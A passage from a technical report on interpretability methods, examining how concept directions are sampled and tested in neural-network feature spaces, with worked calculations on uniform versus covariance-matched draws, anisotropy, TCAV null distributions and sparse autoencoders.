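where the sum runs over all classes. When the network is certain, one probability is near 1 and the others are near 0, so every term is tiny. The gradient is only large near a boundary, and the sensitivities vary most there too.

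The formula also shows that every gradient is a weighted sum of differences between the classes' weight vectors. With three classes, these differences span at most two dimensions. A step in any of the other 18 perpendicular directions changes none of the probabilities. The search covered 20 dimensions, but its scores depended only on where each draw fell in a single plane, which could have been computed from the output weights without a search.

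### The best direction needs no search

The standard deviation has a simple formula at any layer. Let gᵢ be the gradient for input i and ḡ the average gradient over n inputs. The sensitivity of input i is gᵢ · v and the average sensitivity is ḡ · v. The squared score is the variance of the sensitivities:

(1/n) Σᵢ ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)² = vᵀCv, where C = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ.

C is the covariance matrix of the gradients. It depends on the network, the class and the inputs, but not on the direction v. Once we have C, we can compute the score of every direction.

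For the four zebra photographs in the first table of this report, the average gradient is (0.075, 0.1), and the matrix C has diagonal entries 0.011875 and 0.035 and off-diagonal entries of −0.005. For the stripes direction v = (0.6, 0.8), vᵀCv = 0.021875, so the standard deviation along v is about 0.148. Along the perpendicular direction u = (0.8, −0.6), it is about 0.158.

So the new score ranks u above the stripes direction, although u raises the zebra probability for only two of the four photographs and its average sensitivity is zero. This is because the variance does not depend on the average. A direction that raised the zebra probability by the same amount for every photograph would have a standard deviation of zero and rank last. The score is higher when a direction's effect differs more between inputs, which may or may not be what the user wants. Without subtracting ḡ, we get the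 average squared sensitivity, which is high for any large effect, whether or not it is consistent. Both versions give v and −v the same score, so the user still has to check which of the two raises the probability.

The highest-scoring direction is the leading eigenvector of C, and its squared score is the largest eigenvalue. In the zebra example, this direction is roughly (0.20, −0.98), with a standard deviation of 0.19. Each later eigenvector is the highest-scoring direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This is principal component analysis applied to gradients instead of activations. At a layer with 190,608 dimensions, C would have 36 billion entries, but with 500 photographs, the 500 × 500 table of dot products between the centred gradients is enough to find the eigenvectors.

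Random draws can only approximate the highest-scoring direction, which is the leading eigenvector. The squared score of a uniform draw is, on average, the mean of all the eigenvalues, and draws closer to the leading eigenvectors score higher. If one eigenvalue dominates in a 20-dimensional space, the best of 500 draws typically lies about 50 degrees from its eigenvector and has about 65 per cent of the maximum standard deviation. If the aim is a large effect on the class, one can optimise for it directly, so random draws would need some other advantage, such as a variety of directions that people can name.

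### What would a null direction be?

Efron's model assumes that some candidates are null and others are real, but directions drawn uniformly and scored by vᵀCv don't fall into two such groups. Their scores form one continuous distribution whose shape depends on the eigenvalues of C, and the highest-scoring directions are those that happened to land closer to the leading eigenvectors. A low local false discovery rate then means that the upper tail is longer than the fitted normal curve predicts, which can happen without a separate group of concept directions.

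Efron discusses cases without a clean division between null and interesting effects. In one simulation, 90 per cent of the true effects are scattered closely around zero and 10 per cent around 2.5. The fitted null still separates the interesting group well, even though few effects are exactly zero. But if effects vary continuously with no large clump near zero, he suggests estimating their size instead of testing whether they exist. Estimation fits the concept search better, because the scores for a given set of photographs contain no measurement error. The search can simply rank the directions, and the remaining statistical question is whether the ranking holds on new photographs.

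The result of a significance test can depend on what you randomise. Efron describes a set of 15 genes whose average score was 0.842. The p-value was 0.002 when he compared the set with random sets of 15 genes, but 0.048 when he shuffled the labels of the tissue samples. Genes in this set tend to rise and fall together, which makes extreme averages more common, and only shuffling the labels preserves those correlations.

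Uniform directions also ignore correlations between units, whereas the random CAVs in Kim and colleagues' test reflect them. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) derives the distribution of a CAV computed as the difference between two average activations. Its mean is μ_C − μ_R, the difference between the true averages for concept and non-concept inputs. Its covariance is Σ_C/n_C + Σ_R/n_R, where each Σ is the covariance of the activations in one group and each n is the number of examples. When both groups are random photographs from one collection, the mean is zero and only the covariance shapes the distribution, so random CAVs tend to point in directions along which the activations vary a lot. A candidate might easily beat uniform draws, which lack this tendency, and still look ordinary among random CAVs.

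The same formula shows how much a CAV depends on the photographs that are not examples of the concept. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the striped photographs had a mean activation of (4, 4) and the random ones (1, 0), which gave the direction v and a TCAV score of 0.75. If a different random collection has a mean of (0, 7), the difference between the means is (4, −3), so the "stripes" direction becomes u and the score falls to 0.5, although the striped photographs are the same. Collecting more random photographs reduces the noise in the CAV, as Wenkmann and Garreau found, but the direction it settles on still depends on the collection.

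Schnoor and colleagues argue that earlier work largely overlooked this dependence, even though the choice of non-concept inputs is rather arbitrary. The choice of formula seems to matter less. They show that two recent ways of computing a CAV give the same direction when the two groups are equally large, and that a third, ridge regression, approaches that direction when strongly regularised. They also attack the image classifier ResNet-18 by manipulating a CAV to push the sensitivities of three classes towards chosen signs. This worst case gives little idea of how far an ordinary change of photographs would move a score. Wenkmann and Garreau cite more direct evidence from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found in 2023 that CAVs for the same concept can point in very different directions when they come from different image collections.

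Repeating TCAV with new batches from the same collection cannot reveal this problem, because every batch has the same expected mean. The random CAVs also come from that collection, so replacing the collection changes both the concept's direction and the null distribution it is tested against.

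## Why does uniform sampling miss the dense regions of feature space?

Janik and Sankaran admit that uniform draws undersample the directions in which most activations lie, both among the candidates and in the reference null. They report that uniform draws seemed sufficient in their preliminary experiments, but their simulated network had only 20 dimensions, and the problem grows quickly as dimensions are added.

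### What "dense" can mean

Janik and Sankaran have in mind the case where many activations point the same way from the origin. Activations may also vary a lot along one axis or form clusters, and these properties need not coincide. For example, the activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2) all point within 12 degrees of the horizontal axis but vary only along the vertical axis. Four equally large, tight clusters around (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction, so neither the mean nor a PCA would show that all the activations lie near the diagonals.

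Anisotropy is an uneven spread of activations over directions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual form as a narrow cone, in which even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Subtracting the mean activation from every activation largely removes a cone but does not change clusters or unequal variances.

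The distinction matters when someone names a direction by its top inputs. In the first example, every activation has a dot product of 10 with the horizontal axis, so all the inputs tie, even though their activations lie close to that axis.

### One millionth of the sphere

The hidden units in Janik and Sankaran's simulation use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each activation is a vector of 20 non-negative numbers. Such vectors cover a quarter of the circle in two dimensions and an eighth of the sphere in three. Each further dimension halves the share, so in 20 dimensions it is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one millionth. The chance that any of 500 uniform draws lands in that region is about 0.05 per cent. For the 528 ReLU units at one grid position of the GoogLeNet layer, the share is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁹.

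However, a concept direction can point outside this region, even though all activations lie inside it, because the direction describes a change and some units may become less active as a concept becomes stronger. For example, moving from (0, 1) to (1, 0) means moving along (1, −1). CAVs often have negative entries for the same reason. The calculation therefore shows that uniform draws almost never point at an activation, but they could still be useful as directions of change.

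ReLU units also produce a cone on their own. If the inputs to a large ReLU layer are independent standard normal noise, two unrelated activation vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.32, because neither has negative entries to cancel the positive ones.

### The chance of a close hit

Suppose a layer has one concept direction that we would like to find. In d dimensions, the probability that a uniform draw has a cosine of at least t with it is

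P = ½ · I_{1−t²}((d − 1)/2, ½),

for t between 0 and 1, where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in any statistics package. For d = 20 and t = 0.8, which means within about 37 degrees, P is 6.7 in a million. The chance of at least one such hit in 500 draws is about 0.3 per cent. The table shows how quickly the odds worsen.

| Dimensions | Within 60 degrees (cosine at least 0.5) | Within 37 degrees (cosine at least 0.8) |
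|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 × 10²³ |

Counting the opposite of each draw as well doubles these chances, which hardly helps. Having more concept directions to find helps more. If a 20-dimensional layer had 1,000 concept directions, 500 draws would produce about three close hits on average. In 100 dimensions, even a million draws would almost certainly produce no hits this close to any of a million concept directions.

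Uniform sampling misses the dense regions because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.0023 in the 190,608 dimensions of the GoogLeNet layer.

### Two per cent of the squared length

The previous calculation had a single target, but uniform sampling also tends to miss the broader part of feature space where the activations vary most. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and 20 perpendicular directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, in equal parts. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and a uniform draw gives each coordinate the same share on average. The 20 directions therefore get an average of 20/1,000, or 2 per cent, of the draw's squared length, and usually between 1 and 4 per cent.

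A step along a uniformly sampled direction mostly changes the activation in ways that real inputs rarely do, so the network's response to that step may be weak evidence of how it handles real inputs.

Sorting inputs along the draw, by contrast, depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction. If the total variance is 1, each of the 20 directions has a variance of 0.045 and each of the other 980 has about 0.0001. The 20 directions then contribute 0.02 × 0.045 = 0.0009 to the variance of z · v, and the rest contribute about 0.0001. So 90 per cent of the variation between inputs along v still comes from the 20 directions, although they make up only 2 per cent of v. This may help to explain why annotators found patterns in the top sentences of random directions in BERT as often as in those of units. But a name based on those sentences would describe a small part of the direction, and the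 effect of a step along it could come from the other 98 per cent.

### Why the simulated search found something anyway

Janik and Sankaran's simulated search didn't need to draw a direction close to the target, because the standard deviation of the sensitivities increases even with partial alignment. If only one direction matters, a draw with a cosine of 0.4 with it gets 40 per cent of the maximum score, twice as much as a draw with a cosine of 0.2.

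The simulation was also an easy case. All the gradients lay in one plane, and a uniform draw in 20 dimensions has a probability of (1 − s)⁹ of having at least a share s of its squared length in a given plane. This probability is 7.5 per cent for a quarter of the squared length, or about 38 of the 500 draws, and 0.2 per cent for half, or about one draw. A search should therefore include dozens of draws with a noticeable effect.

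In a large network, the same score can rank a direction first even if it is almost irrelevant to the class. Suppose only one direction matters to the class at the GoogLeNet layer. The best of 500 uniform draws would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.007 with it. That draw would rank first with 0.7 per cent of the maximum score, but more than 99.99 per cent of its squared length would be irrelevant to the class. If the important effects were instead spread evenly over all dimensions, every direction would get the same score, so the search could not rank them.

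Partial alignment also mixes concepts together. If the gradients vary equally and independently along two perpendicular concept directions, a sampled direction halfway between them scores as high as either one. The search would flag this mixture, and someone would have to name it.

### Uniform draws are almost never sparse

Reinbold and Westermann (2020) ran into a related problem in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen direction. They wanted to recover the direction from the image, and they needed random directions to test their method. Because researchers usually visualise single units or combinations of a few units, the test directions had to include sparse ones, with most entries at or near zero.

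They measured sparseness with a formula from Hoyer:

sparseness(x) = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where n is the number of dimensions, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖x‖₂ is the length of x. A direction along a single unit scores 1, and one with equal entries scores 0. In four dimensions, (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an absolute sum of 1.4 and scores 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. Reinbold and Westermann computed this score for 10,000 uniform draws in each of 2, 10 and 100 dimensions and found that sparse directions quickly become vanishingly rare. In a large space, nearly every draw scores close to 0.2.

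To fix this, they first pick a target sparseness between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then draw a direction uniformly. A numerical search adjusts this direction until its sparseness matches the target. Highly sparse directions are then sampled as often as any others.

The evidence that this helps is informal. In an earlier version of their method, uniform draws often led the optimisation to a solution that failed on sparse directions, and the new draws made this less likely. They later dropped that version because it was unreliable. For concept discovery, drawing the sparseness first makes sense if concepts usually involve only a few units, as Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment suggests for one image classifier. But the method doesn't use the activations, so it favours the axes of feature space whether or not they are dense.

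### How uneven are real activations?

The participation ratio is a common measure of how evenly the variance is spread across the PCA directions. It equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th direction. It is 1 if one direction has all the variance and d if all d directions have equal variance. In the invented 1,000-dimensional space, it is about 25.

Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured it in the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) of six language models. The table gives the results for the final layer, after subtracting the mean.

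| Model | Dimensions | Participation ratio | Directions holding 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

Variance looks fairly evenly spread across directions in the Qwen models here, but in their middle layers the participation ratio falls to between 1.02 and 1.09. In GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90 per cent of the variance, but a uniformly drawn vector has on average only 2/768, or 0.26 per cent, of its squared length in those directions.

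A few units with very large values often cause the imbalance. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, found that a single unit held 59 per cent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but that no unit held more than 1.4 per cent in OLMo-3-7B. The participation ratios were 1.0, 1.5 and 43, respectively. Rescaling every unit to the same variance raised them to 39, 89 and 94. Much of the unevenness in the first two models therefore came from differences in scale between units.

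Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, seem to contradict this. In models including Llama-3.1-8B, they report an effective rank of about 90 per cent of the dimensions for the residual stream and about 60 per cent for the outputs of attention, the step in which a model moves information between words. These figures are high partly because they left out activations of extreme length, and partly because their measure uses standard deviations instead of variances, which gives weakly used directions more influence. By this measure, the invented space has an effective rank of about 560 out of 1,000, even though 2 per cent of its dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance. A high effective rank therefore shows that activations use most dimensions at least a little, but they may use them very unevenly.

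Wang and colleagues also show that when sparse autoencoders begin training with random directions, as they usually do, some of these directions become dead features, which respond to none of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Layers with a lower effective rank had more dead features. In an autoencoder with a million features trained on attention outputs, 87 per cent were dead. Starting all the directions in the subspace where the activations vary most, together with changing the optimiser, reduced this to less than 1 per cent.

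There is also evidence of cones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between activations of different prompts is about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. Pythia-70m also had the most evenly spread variance in Quemy's table, so this model family seems to combine a narrow cone with a fairly even spread around its centre. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) looks at the vectors that language models assign to tokens before the first layer. In almost all the models, most pairs have a positive cosine, and cosines near −1 seem never to occur.

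A dense region need not correspond to a concept. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), averaging the activations over all tokens gave a cosine similarity of nearly 1 for almost any pair of words, even random pairs. A single token near the start of the text had such a large activation that it dominated the average whatever the words were.

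The results also depend on which activations a researcher collects. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that activations on tightly constrained prompts have fewer than 20 effective dimensions, in models with thousands of dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found a participation ratio of about 9 to 15 at the token just before the reply in four chat models. In three of these models, he also measured tokens in the request itself, where the ratio was 2.6 to 9.4 times as high.

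A real concept direction may account for only a modest share of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines a direction that separates true from false statements. Across nine tasks, this direction accounted for an average of 7.5 per cent of the variance, while the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it accounted for 26.9 per cent. On one task, the truth direction accounted for only 0.5 per cent. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a uniformly drawn direction would account for 0.025 per cent on average, so even 0.5 per cent would be 20 times the expected share. Favouring high-variance directions could therefore bring a search closer to the truth direction, although the direction with the most variance would not be the truth direction itself.

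Bernas and colleagues argue that training makes activations uneven because it reinforces directions that the activations already use. In ten language models, they compared the training gradients along the main activation directions with those along perpendicular ones. Early in training, the gradients often had at least ten times as much energy (squared size) per dimension along the main directions, and the gap was generally smaller later on. The gap is partly a result of how gradients are calculated. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's input and an error signal, so it tends to be larger along directions in which the input varies more.

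### A null that is too easy to beat

A uniform null can be too easy to beat when the candidates come from a method that uses the activations, such as a CAV, PCA or a sparse autoencoder.

If squared scores in the invented space are distributed across directions like the variance, any direction within the 20 dense dimensions has a squared score of 0.045. Uniform draws average 0.001, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Every direction in the dense subspace, even one picked at random, would therefore score higher than all the draws in practically any uniform reference set and get the smallest possible p-value. The test would correctly show that these directions score higher than uniform draws, but this would not be evidence that they represent concepts.

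*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) illustrates the size of this bias in a real model. The study looks for layers of a Llama model that partly undo what the previous layer added, using a cosine below −0.1 between the two contributions as the cutoff. Cosines between uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.016, which would put the cutoff more than six standard deviations from zero. But each layer's contributions cluster in about 500 to 800 dimensions, and the cosines between contributions from different tokens, which should be unrelated, had a standard deviation of 0.033. The cutoff is then only about three standard deviations from the mean. If the cosines are roughly normal, unrelated contributions would fall below the cutoff about 1 time in 600, compared with about 1 in 13 billion if directions were uniform.

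Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, found a similar gap in a test of steering, which adds a vector to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. They built a direction from pairs of examples to make Qwen3-14B less likely to tell users what they want to hear, and it had an average effect of 4.23 on their scale. They compared it with random directions, adjusting the strengths so that all the directions disturbed unrelated text equally. The 95th percentile effect was 2.35 for uniform draws and 3.84 for draws from the eight PCA directions with the most variance. The tested direction beat all 320 draws of each type, but its lead over the 95th percentile fell from 80 per cent for the uniform draws to 10 per cent for the PCA draws.

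The tested direction followed the data closely. Its cosines with the PCA draws had a standard deviation of 0.34, which implies that roughly nine-tenths of its squared length lay in those eight dimensions. The uniform draws were nearly perpendicular to it, as their cosines with it had a standard deviation of 0.014. Outperforming the uniform draws was therefore weak evidence that the direction was related to the intended behaviour.

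A uniform null is too easy to beat only if the network responds strongly to changes along dense directions. It can be too hard to beat if the network largely ignores them, as in GPT-2 small, where Quemy found that the directions with the most variance affected the output less than random directions did.

One alternative is a covariance-matched null, which draws reference directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes this null as a test of whether any direction typical of the activations would have the same effect. That is usually the more relevant comparison for a candidate derived from the data. But when one direction dominates the variance, nearly all the reference directions line up with it. In Qwen2.5-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that the 95th percentile of the cosine between such draws was 0.995, so a real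 similarity between two directions would be very hard to distinguish from chance.

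## How can the draws follow the data, and what does that cost?

A normal distribution with the activations' covariance can supply candidates as well as a null. It is one of several ways to build candidates from real activations, four of which are listed in the table. In the table, zᵢ is the activation of input i and z̄ is the mean activation over all n inputs. Each method ends by dividing the result by its length.

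| Draw | Recipe | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance-matched | A normal draw with mean zero and the activations' covariance | Only the spread of the activations matters |
| Centred activation | zᵢ − z̄ for one random input | An input differs from the average mainly in one concept |
| Difference | zᵢ − zⱼ for two random inputs | Two inputs differ mainly in one concept |
| Averaged difference | The mean of many such differences | Much the same as the covariance-matched draw |

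Before the division, all four kinds of draw have the same covariance as the activations, up to a constant factor. In the invented 1,000-dimensional space, 20 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance. On average, all four kinds put about 90 per cent of their squared length in those directions, compared with 2 per cent for uniform draws.

The recipes differ in how many inputs they blend. A centred activation uses one input and a difference uses two, while a covariance-matched draw blends all of them. To make one, take an independent standard normal number εᵢ for each input and compute

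w = (1/√n) Σᵢ εᵢ (zᵢ − z̄).

This has exactly the right covariance without computing the huge covariance matrix. An average of many differences approaches the same distribution, by the central limit theorem. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) averages 30 differences between unrelated prompts to make control directions for a study of six language models.

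### Spread without clusters

In the earlier example of four tight, equally large clusters, (1, 1) might hold striped red things, (1, −1) striped things of other colours, (−1, 1) plain red things and (−1, −1) everything else. The two concept directions are then the axes. Because the variance is the same in every direction, a covariance-matched draw is the same as a uniform draw and does not reflect the clusters.

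A centred activation always points along a diagonal, which mixes the two concepts. Differences between activations work better because half of all pairs differ in exactly one concept, and those differences point along an axis. A quarter of pairs differ in both concepts and give a diagonal, and a quarter come from the same cluster and give noise.

This advantage shrinks quickly as concepts are added. With 20 independent concepts, each present in half the inputs, only about 1 pair of inputs in 50,000 differs in exactly one concept. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) estimate in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that a real activation has on the order of 100 active features, so the difference between two activations combines roughly 200 features, about half of them with a minus sign. A sum of that many parts behaves much like a draw from a normal distribution.

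Language models still respond to structure that matching the covariance doesn't capture. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. They passed both through the models and measured how much the vectors grew. Real activations usually grew a little, while synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layer in each model where the two were easiest to tell apart, a real activation grew more than a synthetic one in 96.5 to 99.7 per cent of random pairings.

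They also traced a circle through two activations and measured how fast the output of several layers changed along it. Between two real activations, the output changed rapidly along one stretch and more slowly on either side. Two synthetic activations generally lay in the same region of slow change. The later layers therefore separate real activations in a way they don't separate synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance.

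A generative model could in principle learn the clusters too. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activations. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from activations, so it can turn pure noise into a new activation in many small steps. For the middle layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the generated activations had a Fréchet distance of 5.93 from real ones, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations. However, this distance depends only on means and covariances, so covariance-matched draws should also score close to 2.60.

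A second test is more informative about the finer structure. Real activations were mixed half and half with noise, cleaned up by the diffusion model, and put back into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

The diffusion model serves to repair steered activations and as a source of features. It has little advantage for drawing directions, because a real activation is already an exact sample from the distribution that the diffusion model approximates. Collecting a real activation also takes just one pass through the language model, whereas the diffusion model's longest training run took 5.6 days on a graphics card.

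### Comparing the draws in GPT-2

Lee and Heimersheim compared several of these recipes in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024). They ran GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens of web text and moved each token's activation at the input to layer 6 a distance α along a chosen direction. They increased α from 0 to 101, which is more than the average distance between two real activations at this layer (about 82). At each distance they used the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same, to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

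Differences between two covariance-matched draws changed the predictions more than uniform draws of the same length did. Differences between two real activations had about the same effect as the covariance-matched ones. Repeating the comparison on 15 million tokens gave the same result. These results are averages, and the pattern was less clear in the individual curves examined. The experiment measures only how strongly a direction affects the predictions, not whether a person could name it.

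The result is hard to reconcile with Quemy's finding that the highest-variance directions in GPT-2 small affect the output less than random ones, since covariance-matched draws consist largely of high-variance directions. Their effect may come from directions of moderate variance, or the layers may differ.

Lee and Heimersheim also corrected a flaw in earlier baselines. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved an activation x towards a target t, along the direction t − x. After a share s of the distance, the activation is

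x + s(t − x) = (1 − s)x + st.

Halfway to the target, the activation has lost half of x, so the predictions may change because the model has less information about its input, regardless of what the target adds. SAE directions don't subtract x in this way, so comparing them with this baseline is unfair. Lee and Heimersheim therefore built each direction from two activations other than x, and the effects became smaller for both real and covariance-matched directions.

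In the earlier experiment, real targets had changed the output sooner than covariance-matched targets, as if real activations pointed in special directions. That gap almost disappeared with the new baselines. Heimersheim, who worked on both studies, later added a note to the earlier report saying he was less confident in its result. Both kinds of target involved subtracting x, so the subtraction alone doesn't explain the gap. The endpoint may matter as well, because only a path to a real target, not a synthetic one, ends at an activation the model can produce.

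The new baseline also largely explained a puzzle about SAEs. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the predictions far more than a uniform step of the same length, and an earlier analysis called this error pathological. Covariance-matched steps had nearly the same effect as the reconstruction error at layer 6, although the agreement varied between layers. The SAE's own directions all had more effect than uniform draws, but some had less than covariance-matched draws, depending on the SAE's type and sparsity.

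*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) had already found that adding a random normal vector to the larger GPT-2-XL left the character of its text unchanged, while a vector of similar length derived from random text disrupted it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) moved activations from 1,000 prompts towards real and covariance-matched targets at an early layer of GPT-2 small. The output changed most sharply after an average of 41 steps towards a real target and 52 towards a covariance-matched one. This experiment still used the direction t − x, so it does not contradict the corrected result.

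Finlayson and colleagues' results do not contradict it either, because they show that models respond differently to real and covariance-matched activations as points, whereas Lee and Heimersheim compared directions added to real activations. Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the corrected comparison on a larger model.

### Averaging neighbours

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sampled activations instead of drawing directions. They ran one million random ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and kept the activation at one random spatial position in each. They then used a program called UMAP to arrange the activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, generated a picture for each average, and labelled each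 cell with the class it supported most.

Averaging neighbouring activations keeps what they share and tends to cancel the rest. If 100 activations share one concept and are otherwise unrelated, the concept keeps its full strength in their average, while the unrelated variation shrinks to about a tenth its usual size. A single difference between two activations involves no averaging, so the unrelated variation remains.

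The atlas of one middle layer has recognisable regions for animal heads, fur, water, text, people and fruit. Carter and colleagues also used some cells to design experiments. An atlas comparing grey whales with great white sharks had a cell that seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, and the network switched to the intended class in about two in five cases. This is better evidence than a picture that merely looks meaningful, although they note that not every comparison of classes gives a useful patch.

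An atlas shows combinations of features that occur together in the data, not the separate directions that make them up. What it shows also depends on the grid, because averaging over too large a cell can hide an important feature. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the activations instead, but thought the resulting images were harder to interpret. They found that 100,000 activations were often enough for an atlas, but an atlas can't show a concept that is absent from the photographs, however many activations it uses.

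### How rare concepts get buried

Methods that follow the data favour common concepts. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activation of every input that has it, and a share p of the inputs have it. It then contributes

s² p(1 − p)

to the variance. A concept present in 1 of 10 inputs contributes 0.09s². An equally strong concept present in 1 of 10,000 contributes about 0.0001s², roughly a thousandth as much.

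The table shows what this means in the invented 1,000-dimensional space if the common concept accounts for all the variance along one of the 20 dense directions and nothing else varies along the rare concept's direction. The figures are average shares of a draw's squared length.

| Concept | Uniform draw | Covariance-matched draw |
|---|---|---|
| Present in 1 of 10 inputs | 0.1% | 4.5% |
| Present in 1 of 10,000 inputs | 0.1% | 0.005% |

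Uniform draws give the common and rare concepts equally small shares. Covariance-matched draws increase the common concept's share to 45 times that level but reduce the rare concept's share to a twentieth of it.

A rare concept can contribute more to the variance than a common one if it is strong enough, because its contribution grows with the square of its strength. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses artificial data in which some features appear in 2 per cent of samples with a standard deviation of 1, and others in 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rarer features each contribute 0.02 to the variance, and the more common ones 0.008.

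A rare concept is hard to find in both covariance-matched draws and real activations, but for different reasons. Along the direction of the concept present in 1 of 10,000 inputs, covariance-matched draws have a standard deviation of 0.01s, so a draw with the full strength s would be 100 standard deviations from the mean and will never happen. Real activations contain the concept at full strength once in 10,000 draws and otherwise not at all. A sample of 500 real activations has about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 100,000 includes it about ten times. This difference would hardly affect Lee and Heimersheim's averages.

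Including the concept in a sample is not enough to find it, because it is only one of perhaps 100 features in each of those ten activations. Averaging the ten would bring it out, but someone would first have to know that they belong together. Atlases can help group such activations. A sample of one million activations contains the concept about 100 times, and if UMAP places those 100 in a separate cell, the concept gets its own picture. If they share a cell with 900 others, the concept appears in the average at only a tenth of its strength.

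### Making room for rare concepts

A search could stratify its draws, give rare inputs more weight, or remove directions it has already found. Researchers have tested related ideas when training SAEs, which also tend to miss rare features, but those tests don't show how well these changes would work for drawing directions.

Stratified sampling sorts inputs into groups and draws equally from each. If the rare concept occurs in only one of 1,000 equally common classes, it is present in 1 of 10 inputs of that class, so a search within the class could find it easily. But stratifying by class doesn't help with a concept spread evenly over all classes. Without class labels, the groups must come from clustering, which may also miss rare concepts.

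*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related approach by training SAEs on either random or deliberately diverse selections of activations. Random selection better preserved the SAEs' reconstruction quality and results in intervention tests. Diverse selection often improved scores for automatically generated explanations of the features, but also shifted training towards unusually long activations. Any benefit may therefore come partly from the length of the activations rather than covering more concepts.

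Reweighting keeps every input but gives some more influence. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, replaced the average training loss of an SAE with

(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(t Lᵢ)),

where Lᵢ is the loss on input i, N is the number of inputs and a larger t puts more weight on inputs with a high loss. If nine inputs have a loss of 1 and a tenth has a loss of 3, the tenth gets 86 per cent of the weight at t = 2, compared with 10 per cent in an ordinary average. They report better detection of concepts and more interpretable features, with little change in how well the language model predicts text. However, an input can also have a high loss because it is garbled, and this method would give it more weight too.

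Muhamed and colleagues also tried collecting more relevant data. Starting with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, they retrieved 13.9 million tokens of related text and continued training an SAE on them. Its features covered more of the rare physics words than those of an SAE further trained on general text. But this method must start from examples of the subject, which a search without user-specified examples is meant to avoid.

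*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents a training rule that needs no user-specified examples. The rule compensates for how often each feature is active, so rare features aren't learned more slowly just because they are rare. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, it recovered the features better than the standard rules did, and with fewer updates.

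A simple compromise when drawing directions would be to raise the variance along each PCA direction to a power between 0 and 1 before sampling. A power of 0 gives uniform draws, and a power of 1 gives covariance-matched ones. If each concept has its own PCA direction, a power of ½ reduces the ratio of the common concept's variance to the rare one's from 900 to 30. None of the SAE studies tests this compromise.

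Once the search has found a direction v, it can remove v by replacing each activation z with z − (z · v)v, and then draw again. Removing all 20 dense directions from the invented space eliminates 90 per cent of the variance. The rare concept's share of a covariance-matched draw then rises tenfold, to 0.05 per cent, but this is still half its share of a uniform draw over the full space.

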